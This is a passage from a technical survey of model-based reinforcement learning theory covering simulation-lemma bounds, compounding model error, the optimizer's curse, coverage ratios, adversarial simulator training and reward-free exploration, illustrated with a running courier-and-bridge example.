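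Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma that bounds the value error using the model's average error on the data plus a term for departing from the policy that collected them. They measure both the model error and the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign to an outcome. The departure term is 2√2/(1−γ)² times the square root of the largest divergence between the policies at any state. Earlier couriers took the bridge once in a thousand mornings, so for a courier who always takes it, the divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9, and at γ = 0.99 the term is about 74,000. Keeping the term below 1 would require a divergence of about a billionth. The result correctly identifies the problem, but the bound is too large to be useful for a policy this different from the one that collected the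 data.

Because these errors are local, Ávila Pires and Szepesvári argue against the common objection that planning on a model cannot work until the model is accurate everywhere. They note that even the earliest bound on policy loss, by Whitt in 1978, requires accuracy only in a very localised way. The remaining problem is knowing in advance at which state-action pairs the model must be accurate.

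### Why learned simulators compound their errors

Many learned models predict one step ahead, so planning further ahead means feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, describe two errors that reinforce each other. The model is imperfect, and after the first step its input is wrong as well. The input may even be a state that cannot occur in the real system, and so could not have appeared in the training data. Practitioners call this compounding error, and Luo and colleagues report that some respond by simulating fewer than ten steps at a time.

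The theory is less alarming. Jiang says the value gap grows linearly with the horizon, while Luo and colleagues say it grows quadratically, but the formula is the same. Jiang measures the gap as a share of the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), which absorbs one factor of the horizon. By that measure, linear growth is generally the best one can hope for from one-step data, and many popular methods that learn values without a model do worse when they have to choose a policy, even though models have the worse reputation for compounding errors.

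Jiang's explanation is that the one-step error is already large by the measure the theory uses. The simulation lemma requires a small L1 error, or equivalently a small total variation distance. Learners can achieve this with maximum likelihood, which selects the model under which the observed transitions were most probable. With enough data and a model class that contains the truth, the KL divergence becomes small, and by Pinsker's inequality the L1 error is at most √(2 × KL). But most work with neural networks trains a model to predict a single next state by reducing the squared distance between prediction and outcome. If the true next position is 5.00 metres and the model predicts 5.01, that distance is tiny, but the two distributions have no outcome in common, so the L1 error is 2, the largest possible.

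This may also explain the impossible inputs. A model with a small total variation error would produce real states most of the time. Jiang cites Talvitie (2017), in which models trained on raw pixels readily generated images that the real system could never produce, and errors often accumulated severely. This evidence is only suggestive, and Jiang offers the account as one possible explanation.

Asadi and colleagues train a separate function for each number of steps. Each function predicts the resulting state from the starting state and the whole sequence of actions, so the model never has to use its own predictions as input. In their bound for one-step models, the error at each step is multiplied by the number of steps that remain. Over eight steps, these multipliers add up to 28, compared with 7 for the multi-step model. The multi-step bound is lower only if predicting many steps at once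 is not much harder than predicting one. In experiments on three simulated control tasks, with up to eight steps of lookahead, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model.

Another popular remedy is to ignore the states and train the model to predict rewards over several steps, as the game-playing program MuZero does. Jiang shows that this can favour a wrong model when outcomes are random. Suppose the first step leads with equal probability to a state where "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0, or to one where these rewards are reversed. A wrong model always leads to a third state where either action gives 1/2. If the data come from random actions, the wrong model has an expected squared error of 1/4. The correct model has an error of 1/2, because its simulated coin flips do not match the real ones. More data does not change which model has the lower expected error.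 Under the wrong model, the best policy has a value of 1/2, but its true value is 1 because it chooses its action according to the state it reaches.

### When a small distance is good enough

Squared distance is a reasonable training loss if nearby states have similar values. A value function is Lipschitz with constant L if the values of two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. A prediction that is 0.01 metres off then changes the value by at most 0.01L, and this bound can replace the L1 error in the exact identity. The identity uses the policy's value function in the learned model, so that function must be Lipschitz.

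For random transitions, the matching measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If V is Lipschitz with constant L, then |(P̂−P)V| is at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the two rows. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this measure and show that the model's smoothness governs how its errors grow over several steps. If one step multiplies the distance between two state distributions by at most K, and each prediction adds an error of at most ε, then the error after n steps is at most ε(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)). After 50 steps, the bound is just under 10ε for K = 0.9, 50ε for K = 1 and about 1,160ε for K = 1.1.

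Discounting offsets this growth if γK is below 1. If the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance, the discounted sum of these errors gives a value gap of at most γL_rε/((1−γ)(1−γK)). *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a bound of this form for deterministic transitions, in terms of the distance between predicted and actual states. That bound also includes a factor for how abruptly the policy's action changes with the state.

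Jiang gives linear control with quadratic costs as a suitable case. If the noise is Gaussian and its distribution is known, minimising squared distance is the same as maximum likelihood, and the value functions are quadratic and therefore smooth. The Wasserstein distance does not help in the courier example, where the two states are home and stranded. If those states are one unit apart, the value function has L = 100 and the distance between the rows is 0.01, which gives the same one-step error of 1 as before. A narrow bridge without railings would be worse still, because an error of one metre in the courier's predicted position may be the difference between the bridge and the river, where the value is entirely different.

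In continuous state spaces, however, total variation error can stay at its maximum no matter how much data is collected. The observed frequencies from n draws put all their probability on at most n points, and a distribution with a density gives those points probability 0, so the L1 error of the raw frequencies stays at its maximum of 2. Under mild conditions, the Wasserstein distance does shrink as data accumulate. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024) therefore use it in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* to bound the policy loss of certainty equivalence. They credit earlier work with much of the result for discounted values.

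Let w be the largest Wasserstein distance between true and estimated rows at any pair, and take the rewards as known. If the true process satisfies γK < 1, its optimal value function is Lipschitz with constant at most L_r/(1−γK). Zhou and colleagues then prove

policy loss ≤ 2γL_r w/((1−γ)²(1−γK)).

If the learned model is equally smooth, with the same K, one factor of the horizon disappears:

policy loss ≤ 2γL_r w/((1−γ)(1−γK)).

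With γ = 0.99, K = 0.9, L_r = 1 and w = 0.001, the bound is about 182 if only the true process is known to be smooth, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100. If the learned model is smooth too, the bound falls to about 1.8. This is a practical reason for a learner to check or enforce the smoothness of its own model. Neither bound changes if the optimal policy switches actions abruptly between neighbouring states.

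The condition γK < 1 excludes many systems in which small differences grow. At γ = 0.99, it fails if differences grow by 2% per step. Zhou and colleagues also prove bounds that need no Lipschitz condition and depend only on the largest one-step error, measured with the optimal value functions of the two processes. For the courier, these errors are 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 with the true values and 1 with the model's. The resulting bound on the policy loss is 99 × 1.8, or about 178, while the actual loss is 29.75. Like the classical lemma, the bound counts the error at the bridge on every day of the horizon, although a courier can get stranded only once.

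## Why planning seeks out the model's errors

The error in a model's estimate of a policy's value depends on the model's errors at the state-action pairs the policy visits. Planning makes this problem worse because it uses the same model to choose the policy. A policy can rank first because it is the best one or because the model overestimates the value of some of its actions, and it is impossible to tell which from the model alone.

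### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a decision-maker has unbiased estimates X₁, …, X_k of the true values μ₁, …, μ_k of k options, and picks the option with the highest estimate. The maximum is a convex function, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function is at least the function of the averages. Therefore

E[max X_i] ≥ max E[X_i] = max μ_i.

The option picked is worth at most max μ_i, so its estimate is too high on average, unless the option that is really best always has the highest estimate.

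Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options the highest estimate averages 1.54, and with a thousand it averages 3.24. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still gets 0.54 less than estimated on average. The original figure for this shortfall was 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

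Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision-maker starts from a prior distribution over the true values and replaces each estimate with its posterior mean, which pulls noisy estimates towards the prior mean. If the prior is right, the average disappointment is zero whichever option the decision-maker picks.

In an MDP, the bias can make a whole branch of the future look attractive. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, cited here as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has an example in which going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards are normally distributed with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so left is the worse choice. But if there are ten actions and the learner has tried each once, the best of them appears to be worth 1.44 on average, and the learner goes left 99.8% of the time. Even after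 a hundred tries of each action, it goes left about 82% of the time.

The courier's mistake has the same cause. If many couriers each had an independent log of 100 bridge crossings, their estimates of the failure probability would average 0.01, the true value. In 37% of the logs there is no failure, so the courier values the bridge at 100 and crosses. In the other 63% the estimated risk is at least 0.01, and the courier takes the road. On average, the couriers expect 87.3 from their chosen route and get 69.1. The whole difference comes from the logs with no failures, which understate the risk. A courier whose log has three failures overestimates the risk threefold, but this does no harm, because the courier takes the road and the model's value for the road is correct.

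### The bias in a real dataset

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, measured the effect with data from a mail-order clothing catalogue, covering 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. A customer's state recorded how recently, how often and at what average price the customer had bought, each at one of four levels, giving 64 states. On each mailing date the firm chose whether to send the customer a catalogue, which cost about 65 cents. Mannor and colleagues treated the model estimated from all the customers as the truth and checked how well smaller samples reproduced it.

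For a policy fixed in advance, the bias was negligible. They split the data into 250 parts and used each to estimate the value of the firm's existing mailing policy, with a discount factor of 0.98. The estimates averaged $28.65 per customer, against a true value of $28.54, with a standard deviation of $0.97. Some bias is unavoidable because the value is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities. But it shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of observations at the least-sampled pair the policy uses, whereas the standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n.

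This reassurance depends on having plenty of data at every state-action pair that matters. With 100 crossings per log, the bridge's average value across the courier's models is about 63, compared with a true value of 50.25, so the estimates are biased upward by about 13 even before the planner chooses an action.

Choosing a policy introduced a much larger bias in the catalogue data too. Mannor and colleagues estimated a model from 1% of the data, computed its optimal policy and evaluated that policy on the remaining 99%. The model's prediction was about $2.10 too high, or about 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59. The best policy would have earned the firm about $5 more per customer than its existing one, so the error was about two fifths of the available gain. With 20% of the data, the prediction was still 1.6% too high, and the chosen policy earned 0.9% less than the best one.

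Mannor and colleagues recommend evaluating the chosen policy on data not used to choose it. This removes the selection bias from the forecast but does not improve the policy, and it works only if the fresh data contain enough of what the policy will do. Holding back half of the courier's log would not help, because neither half contains a failure. A second log with another 100 crossings would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

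### The coverage ratio

The coverage ratio limits how much larger a model's average error can be under the chosen policy than on the data. Let e(s,a) be the L1 error at a pair, ρ(s,a) the pair's share of the data and d(s,a) its occupancy under the policy. The coverage ratio C is the largest value of d(s,a)/ρ(s,a), so d(s,a) ≤ Cρ(s,a) everywhere. Substituting this into the occupancy-weighted bound on the value gap gives

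value gap ≤ (γ/(2(1−γ)²)) Σ d(s,a) e(s,a) ≤ (γ/(2(1−γ)²)) · C · Σ ρ(s,a) e(s,a).

The last sum is the average error on the data, which is 0.00002 for the courier's log. If the courier always crosses, C is the bridge's occupancy of 0.5025 divided by its 0.001 share of the log, or 502.5. The bound is then 4,950 × 502.5 × 0.00002 = 49.75, which equals the actual value gap because the only error is at the pair with the largest ratio.

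This calculation leaves out the stranded state. The policy spends almost half its discounted time there and the log contains no visits to it, so its ratio is infinite. The derivation needs the ratio only at state-action pairs where the model may be wrong, so the stranded state can be left out only because the courier already knows that, once stranded, it stays stranded and earns nothing.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same argument to bound the policy loss. If π̂ is optimal in the learned model and π* is the best policy in reality, then

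policy loss ≤ (γ/(1−γ)²) · ½(C(π̂) + C(π*)) · average error.

They show that this bound is tight, since the two sides are equal in some cases. The ratio for π* is unavoidable, because no method can be expected to match a policy that mostly visits states with hardly any data. They regard the ratio for π̂ as the main drawback of learning from a fixed dataset. Nobody knows π̂ in advance, and its ratio is likely to be large in practice. The model may be badly wrong where data are scarce, and if its errors there are optimistic, the planner will choose a policy that visits those states.

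At γ = 0.99 no value gap can exceed 100, so the bound on the gap rules nothing out once C times the average error reaches about 0.02. With an average error of 0.00002, this happens when the ratio C is about 1,000. A policy has such a ratio if it spends half its discounted time at a state-action pair that makes up one two-thousandth of the data. If nobody in the log had ever crossed the bridge, the ratio would be infinite and the average error would be exactly 0, however dangerous the bridge was.

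Spreading the data evenly limits the ratio for every policy, since no occupancy exceeds 1. In an MDP with 200 pairs, C is then at most 200. But to guarantee a value gap of at most 1 for every policy, the average error must be below about 0.000001. An average that small over 200 pairs allows an error of at most 0.0002 at any one pair, which is the simulation lemma's limit on the largest error. A bound on the average error is therefore enough to cover every policy only if it is small enough to imply a small worst-case error.

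Ross and Bagnell avoid the unknown ratio by collecting data in rounds. Each time, they draw half the new transitions from a fixed exploration distribution and half from the policy that is optimal in the current model. They then refit the model to all the data so far and plan again. Within each round's new data, the current policy's ratio is at most 2, and their guarantee no longer depends on C(π̂). Engineers had long worked in a similar way, testing a controller, collecting data where it failed and improving the model there. For the courier, this would mean crossing the bridge until the log contained enough failures.

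### When a policy exploits its simulator

Researchers who train policies inside learned simulators call the problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) defines it as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to get high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because an optimiser that tries many policies and keeps those with high simulated returns will also keep those whose returns are high only because of the model's errors.

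*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a stricter definition based on rankings. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another and the true process ranks them in the opposite order. The paper proves that on large sets of policies, such as any open set of randomised policies, a model avoids this only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true process does, apart from trivial cases in which all policies have the same value.

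An inaccurate model does not always lead to bad decisions. If the courier crosses with some fixed probability each day, then for any failure probability above 0.0025, crossing more often is worse. A model with p = 0.03 therefore ranks all these policies correctly, even though it triples the true risk. In larger problems, a model is unlikely to rank every policy correctly, but the two policies it puts in the wrong order may have nearly equal value, or may be ones that no planner would choose. The paper therefore also defines a version that ignores small reversals. It then derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out larger ones.

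Planners do not always exploit model errors noticeably in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. *Dream-MPC* suggests this is probably because its method looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so an error has little time to grow before the planner observes the real state again. This evidence comes from one task, and replanning would not help the courier, who may already be stranded by the time a new plan is needed.

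### Training the simulator against an adversary

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to train simulators for the use that planners will make of them. The usual training objective rewards accuracy on average over the data. They replace it with

min over models M̂, max over policies π, of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

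where M is the real process. This describes a game in which one player picks a model and an adversary picks the policy whose value the model gets most wrong. Keeping the largest value gap small also limits the policy loss under certainty equivalence. In the courier's case, the adversary would choose to cross every day, and the model player could reduce the gap of 49.75 only by correcting the failure probability.

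Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so Dann and colleagues replace the adversary with a critic, a function D that gives each transition a score between −1 and 1. They train the critic to make the average score of real next states differ as much as possible from that of simulated ones, and they train the model to make the two averages equal. At any one state-action pair, the largest possible difference equals the L1 error. For the bridge, the best critic scores "stranded" as 1 and "back home" as −1, which gives a difference of 0.02.

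This substitution makes the game practical but brings back the original problem. The critic's scores are averaged over the data, so the objective for the courier's log is again only 0.00002. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution removes the part of the objective that depended on policies. To bound the value gap, they need a coverage constant κ, which corresponds to C. Their occupancies do not sum to 1, so κ is larger than C by a factor of 1/(1−γ). For the courier, κ is about 50,000 and the bound is again 49.75. The guarantee does not hold if the data do not cover the states an adversarial policy would visit.

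They therefore let the learner decide where to collect data, using what they call the Error-MDP. It has the same states, actions and true transition probabilities as the real process, but the reward at each pair is the model's one-step error there, measured by the Wasserstein distance. A policy that does well in the Error-MDP visits places where the model is wrong. If the value functions in the learned model are Lipschitz with constant L, then

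largest value gap over all policies ≤ γL × the optimal value of the Error-MDP.

The theorem proves only an upper bound, though Dann and colleagues call it a duality and describe the two problems as formally equivalent. The policy with the largest total error need not have the largest value gap, because errors can cancel out or have no effect on the value.

A policy's total error in the Error-MDP can be very different from its value gap, as an extra route for the courier shows. Suppose a path through a park gives a reward of 0.5 a day and ends at one of two gates with equal probability. The gates are one unit apart, and the courier's expected future reward is the same from either. If the model always predicts the same gate, its one-step error is 0.5, and taking the park path every day collects a total error of 50 but has a value gap of 0. Home and stranded are also one unit apart, and crossing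 the bridge every day collects a total error of only about 0.5 but has a value gap of 49.75. The optimal policy of the Error-MDP would therefore take the park path every day. The theorem still holds, but its bound is 4,950, while no value gap can exceed 100.

Dann and colleagues motivate their approach with a similar example, a television showing static in the background. A simulator that ignores the static predicts poorly but is perfect for planning under their original objective. However, a critic and the error reward can both score the static itself. The distraction fades as data accumulate if the model can learn the random distribution of the static or the gates; otherwise, the error remains and keeps drawing data collection toward it.

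Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) had already treated model error as a reward in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They defined an MDP with the same Wasserstein reward, considered a policy that maximises it, and used the result to decide how far ahead to trust the model from each state. Dann and colleagues use the same idea to choose new data. They also prove that if the model player and the player choosing the data both learn well enough, their average strategies approach an equilibrium of a regularised version of the game. The proof relies on the error being convex in the model's probabilities, and this convexity does not carry over to the weights of a neural network.

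### Where the improvement came from

Dann and colleagues first illustrate the method in a two-dimensional world divided by a wall with a narrow gap. A strong wind blows inside the gap, which randomly collected data hardly cover. The critic identified the gap as a source of large errors, and the next rounds of data collection concentrated there. The final model predicted the wind correctly.

They then tested prediction accuracy in five simulated control environments. The initial data under-represented regions where the dynamics change abruptly, such as ground contacts and joint limits. The baseline was a model fitted to these data by maximum likelihood. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error of both methods.

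| Environment | Average error, baseline | Average error, adversarial | Sensitive regions, baseline | Sensitive regions, adversarial | Reduction in sensitive regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20× |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55× |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86× |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86× |
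| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74× |

The trade-off was clearest in Pendulum, where one model had a higher average error than the other but less than half the error in the sensitive regions. Someone choosing between them by average error would pick the model that is worse where the dynamics are hardest to predict. In HalfCheetah, the sensitive regions were barely harder to predict than the rest, and the error fell by about the same factor everywhere.

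The baseline was trained only on the biased initial data, while the adversarial method also collected new data from the regions it predicted badly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversarial objective. A maximum-likelihood model trained on the same new data might have improved just as much.

A further experiment is more informative about planning. Each method learned a simulator from a million steps in the real environment. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside that simulator and measured its return in the real environment. The four tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, a pendulum and a reaching arm. Policies trained with the adversarial method came close to the optimal return in all four, while those trained with the baseline succeeded only at balancing the pole.

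Here the baseline did collect its own data, using a policy trained to earn the task reward. The adversarial method trained its data-collecting policy on an equal mixture of task reward and the critic's error score. According to the appendix, the adversarial method's final simulator was a second model, fitted to the collected data by maximum likelihood (ordinary log-loss), rather than the model trained against the critic. Both final simulators were therefore fitted in much the same way and differed mainly in their data. The result is good evidence for collecting data where the model is wrong, but it provides little evidence about whether adversarial fitting is better than maximum likelihood on the same data.

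Ross and Bagnell's method would have been a useful baseline. It collects data with the policy that looks best in the current model, so it goes directly to states whose value the model overestimates. Training a policy on real rewards does not particularly steer it toward those states. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain requires a critic and how much would come from collecting data with the policy that looks best in the model.

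### Does worst-case accuracy waste effort?

An adversary free to choose any policy may focus on errors that no sensible policy would encounter. Dann and colleagues give the example of a robot that has already fallen over, whose flailing is hard to predict and irrelevant to walking. In practice, they therefore look for the policy with the largest model error among those that achieve some minimum return on the task. Their experiments soften this constraint by using the mixture of task reward and error score.

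This answers the objection about fallen robots, but a minimum return measured in reality can also exclude the policies that exploit the model, because they look good in the model and do badly in reality. Crossing the bridge every day earns only 50.25, so if the minimum were 70, the adversary could not choose that policy and might miss the error that misleads the courier. The softer version can fail in the same way. With equal weight on both parts and one unit between home and stranded, crossing every day scores 50.25 plus about 0.5, while the road scores 80.

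Measuring competence in the learned model would be safer. The policy loss depends only on the model's errors about the best policy and the one planning selects in it, so the model has to be accurate about the set of policies that are really good or look good in the model. This set includes daily crossing, which the model values at 100, but excludes a policy that leaves a robot lying on the floor, unless the model mistakenly gives it a high value. Bounding the worst-case error over this smaller set avoids most of the waste and still covers the errors that planning would exploit.

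The set changes whenever the model does, so the learner has to keep checking new candidates. Dann and colleagues assume that the learner can run these checks in the real environment. They suggest reweighting existing data when the learner cannot, but they did not test this. Reweighting would not help the courier, because none of the 100 crossings in the data failed and reweighting cannot add failures.

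## How accurate the model must be for one task, several tasks or every task

The simulation lemma requires a small L1 error at every state-action pair because its guarantee covers every policy under every reward function. Planning for one known reward function requires much less accuracy. This is the best argument against requiring uniformly small error, but it applies only while the task stays the same.

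### One known reward

Take again the MDP with 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a sampler for every pair. To guarantee every policy's value to within 1, the simulation lemma asks for about 2.1 billion samples per pair. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, prove that certainty equivalence finds a policy with a loss of at most ε from about

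1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per pair, or SA/((1−γ)³ε²) in total,

where A is the number of actions. For ε = 1 that is a million per pair, before a constant and a logarithmic factor of about 13. The formula matches the lower bound by Azar, Munos and Kappen for ε up to 1, apart from constants and logarithms.

Apart from the logarithm, the number of states matters only because it determines the number of pairs. The length of a row has no effect, so in a large problem the plan can be good even when the learner's estimate of a row has an L1 error close to the maximum. Suppose there are a million states and the planner accepts a loss of 10, a tenth of the largest possible value. The formula then gives 10,000 samples per pair. If a row spreads its probability evenly over the million states, 10,000 samples reach at most 1% of them, and the L1 error is at least 1.98 out of a possible 2. Fifty times as many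 samples, to allow for the constant and the logarithm, would still leave an error of about 1.2.

This is possible because mistakes about next states with similar values cancel in the expected next value.

The proof bounds the value gaps of the truly best policy and the chosen one. Each gap is a sum of one-step errors (P̂−P)V. For the best policy, V can be the true optimal value function, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. This argument gives a sample requirement that grows as 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is one factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), more than necessary.

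The extra factor appears because Hoeffding's inequality allows the next state's value to be anywhere from 0 to 100 at every step. Following Azar and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues use the variance of that value instead. This variance cannot be large at every step, because with suitable discounting the variances of the steps add up to the variance of the total reward, and the total reward always lies between 0 and 100. With n samples per pair, using the variance lowers the limit on the accumulated error from about 10,000/√n to about 1,400/√n, ignoring the logarithm. For the courier's bridge, the next state's value has a standard deviation of only 5. A courier who always takes the bridge makes about 50 crossings in discounted terms, so the accumulated error is about 250/√n.

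For the chosen policy, V depends on the sample, and Agarwal and colleagues remove this dependence one state at a time. They replace a state s with an absorbing state of fixed value u and solve the rest of the learned model. The resulting value function does not depend on the samples drawn at s, so the usual inequalities apply to those samples. If u equals the value that the learned model assigns to s, the replacement changes no other value. This value is unknown in advance, but a grid of 1/(1−γ)² candidates comes close enough. With γ = 0.99, covering all 10,000 candidates adds only 9.2 to the logarithm.

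The theorem holds for losses up to 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 here. The earlier guarantee by Azar and colleagues for the chosen policy held only for losses up to 1/√((1−γ)S), or 0.01 in the example with a million states. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues report that Li and co-authors later covered the full range by adding small random perturbations to the planning problem. The planner must also solve the learned model very precisely, because the theorem's bound multiplies the planning error by 9/(1−γ). A planning error of 0.001 could add 0.9 to the loss.

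The learner still cannot neglect any state-action pair. The sampler visits the bridge as often as the road, and the proof requires (P̂−P)V to be small at all pairs at once, so the theorem is still a worst-case guarantee over pairs. It relaxes only the accuracy required within each row, from S separate probabilities to one weighted sum. This doesn't help the courier, because the bridge has only two possible outcomes and its row therefore contains a single unknown number.

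### Every policy at once

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues reach a similar result by a more elementary route, for episodes of H steps whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Choosing one recorded outcome for every pair and step gives a deterministic world, in which any policy has a definite value. The value of a policy in the learned model is exactly its average value over all such worlds. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent quantities then limits the error for one policy, and a union bound extends this to all A^(SH) deterministic policies. The total number of samples is of the order of

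(SAH³/ε²)·ln(1/δ) + (S²AH⁴/ε²)·ln A.

The term with ln(1/δ) matches a lower bound proved for this setting, and the term with ln A comes from covering every policy. With 50 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the ln A term is larger unless δ is below about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. The proof is simple, but at any realistic confidence level the sample size it gives is far larger than one task needs.

A guarantee for every policy is useful when an engineer tunes a policy by hand against the learned model, or compares candidates from several programs, and then wants to know how each would really perform. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) study this problem for logged episodes in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They write d_m for the smallest nonzero probability with which the logging policy visits any state-action pair at any step, and they assume that the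 logging policy can reach every state that some policy can reach. The table gives their episode counts without constants and logarithms, first as formulas and then as numbers for S = 100, A = 10, H = 20 and the best possible coverage, d_m = 1/1000.

| Policies whose values must be accurate to within ε | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance | H²/(d_m ε²) | 4×10⁵/ε² |
| Policies almost optimal in the learned model | H³/(d_m ε²) | 8×10⁶/ε² |
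| Every deterministic policy | H³S/(d_m ε²) | 8×10⁸/ε² |
| Every policy, randomised ones included | H⁴S/(d_m ε²) | 1.6×10¹⁰/ε² |
| Every policy, through the simulation lemma | H⁴S²/(d_m ε²) | 1.6×10¹²/ε² |

"Almost optimal" here means within √H/S, or about 0.045, of the best value in the learned model. A planner that solves the learned model well will choose a policy from this group, so the second row is enough for planning. It efficiently bounds the worst-case error over only the policies that planning might select, and in this example it reduces the requirement by a factor of 100 compared with covering every deterministic policy.

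The separate bound for randomised policies is looser than it needs to be. At any one state and step, a policy's value changes linearly with the probabilities it gives to the actions, in both the true process and the learned model. Some deterministic policy therefore has the largest value gap, so the count for deterministic policies is also enough for randomised ones. Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound of H³/(d_m ε²), which matches the count for almost optimal policies. Their results do not settle whether covering every policy requires the additional factor of S.

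They also ran a small simulation with two states, two actions and 2,048 logged episodes, varying the episode length H. For a fixed policy, the error in the estimated value grew in proportion to H. The loss of the policy chosen by planning grew as H^1.5, as the theory predicts.

All of these counts depend on d_m, which is seldom as large as 1/1000 in a log that nobody designed. If the earlier couriers crossed the bridge on 1 morning in 1,000, and 1 crossing in 100 failed, the chance of being stranded on the second morning was 1 in 100,000. The count for a single fixed policy would then be 4×10⁷/ε² for 20-day episodes, a hundred times the figure in the table. The formula gives this higher count even if everyone already knows what happens in that rare state.

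### Any reward, revealed later

Jin and colleagues proved that in reward-free exploration, where the rewards are unknown until the data have been collected, the number of samples needed per state-action pair again grows with the number of states.

Their proof begins with one state that leads to many others, each of which the agent can never leave. Suppose there are 100 of these outcomes and every action gives each of them a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. A reward function assigns a reward of 1 to half of the outcomes and 0 to the rest. The best action is the one most likely to reach the rewarded half, and each action's probability of doing so could be anything from 0.45 to 0.55. For one such reward function, the learner needs to estimate only one sum of 50 probabilities per action. But there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose the rewarded half, and a learner that can find the best action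 for all of them must know which outcomes each action favours. In effect, it has learned each action's row of transition probabilities in L1, which takes on the order of SA/ε² episodes for this single state.

The factor 2^S in the L1 bound also comes from counting such sets, but here each set is a task someone might assign.

To extend the argument to many states, Jin and colleagues put about S such states at the ends of a binary tree that the learner can navigate with certainty. An extra reward of 1 at one of these states forces any good policy to go there and choose well. Since the reward may be at any of them, the learner has to know all the rows, and the required number of episodes rises to S²A/ε². If the permanent outcomes give reward at every remaining step, the loss from a mistake is multiplied by about H, and the required number of episodes by H².

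Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, raise the lower bound by another factor of H, to H³S²A/ε², for processes whose transition probabilities change from step to step. In their construction, the learner may wait before entering the tree, and the unknown probabilities depend on when it enters. A reward function can require entry at a particular step, so the learner must know a separate set of these probabilities for each possible entry time. The bound matches the best known algorithm up to logarithmic factors. If the rewards come from a limited set whose size is polynomial in S, A and H, the leading term is only H³SA/ε².

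With S = 100, A = 10 and H = 20, these formulas give 8×10⁸/ε² episodes to cover every reward function and 8×10⁶/ε² to cover a limited set. Several tasks need only slightly more episodes than one because a union bound over tasks adds only the logarithm of their number, which is 13.8 for a million reward functions. If the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode, the count for every reward function falls to about 4×10⁷/ε².

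The leading terms overstate the saving for a limited set, because Ridel and Cohen's algorithm also needs S²AH⁴/ε episodes to find a good exploration policy. In the example, this is 1.6×10¹⁰/ε episodes. For ε = 1, that is 20 times as many as the best algorithm for every reward needs in total. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the limited set needs fewer episodes only when ε is below about 0.05, while the total reward of an episode can be as high as 20. The corresponding term for the earlier method by Li and co-authors is far larger, at 6.4×10¹⁹/ε.

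When rewards are unknown, an exploration policy has to collect data for every policy that might be wanted later. Ridel and Cohen show that a single policy can do this evenly. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of its visit probabilities over all combinations of state, action and step, a sum that falls sharply if the policy almost never visits one of them. For any other policy, the ratio of that policy's visit probability to the explorer's, averaged over all combinations, is then at most 1. Finding the maximising policy requires knowing the transition probabilities, so their algorithm approximates it and excludes combinations that are very hard to reach.

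A learner also has to know when to stop. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, give a rule based on a single number for each pair and step that limits the error for every policy and every reward. After n visits, the number at a pair is roughly

(largest possible remaining reward) × √(2β/n) + the expected number at the next state,

where β grows slowly with n and with the required confidence. The expectation uses the learned probabilities and assumes the worst action at the next state. The learner always moves towards the largest number and stops when the one at the start falls below ε/2. At the courier's bridge, with 100 crossings and β = 5, the first part alone is nearly a third of the largest remaining reward. The rule would therefore flag the bridge as poorly known, even though no crossing in the log had failed.

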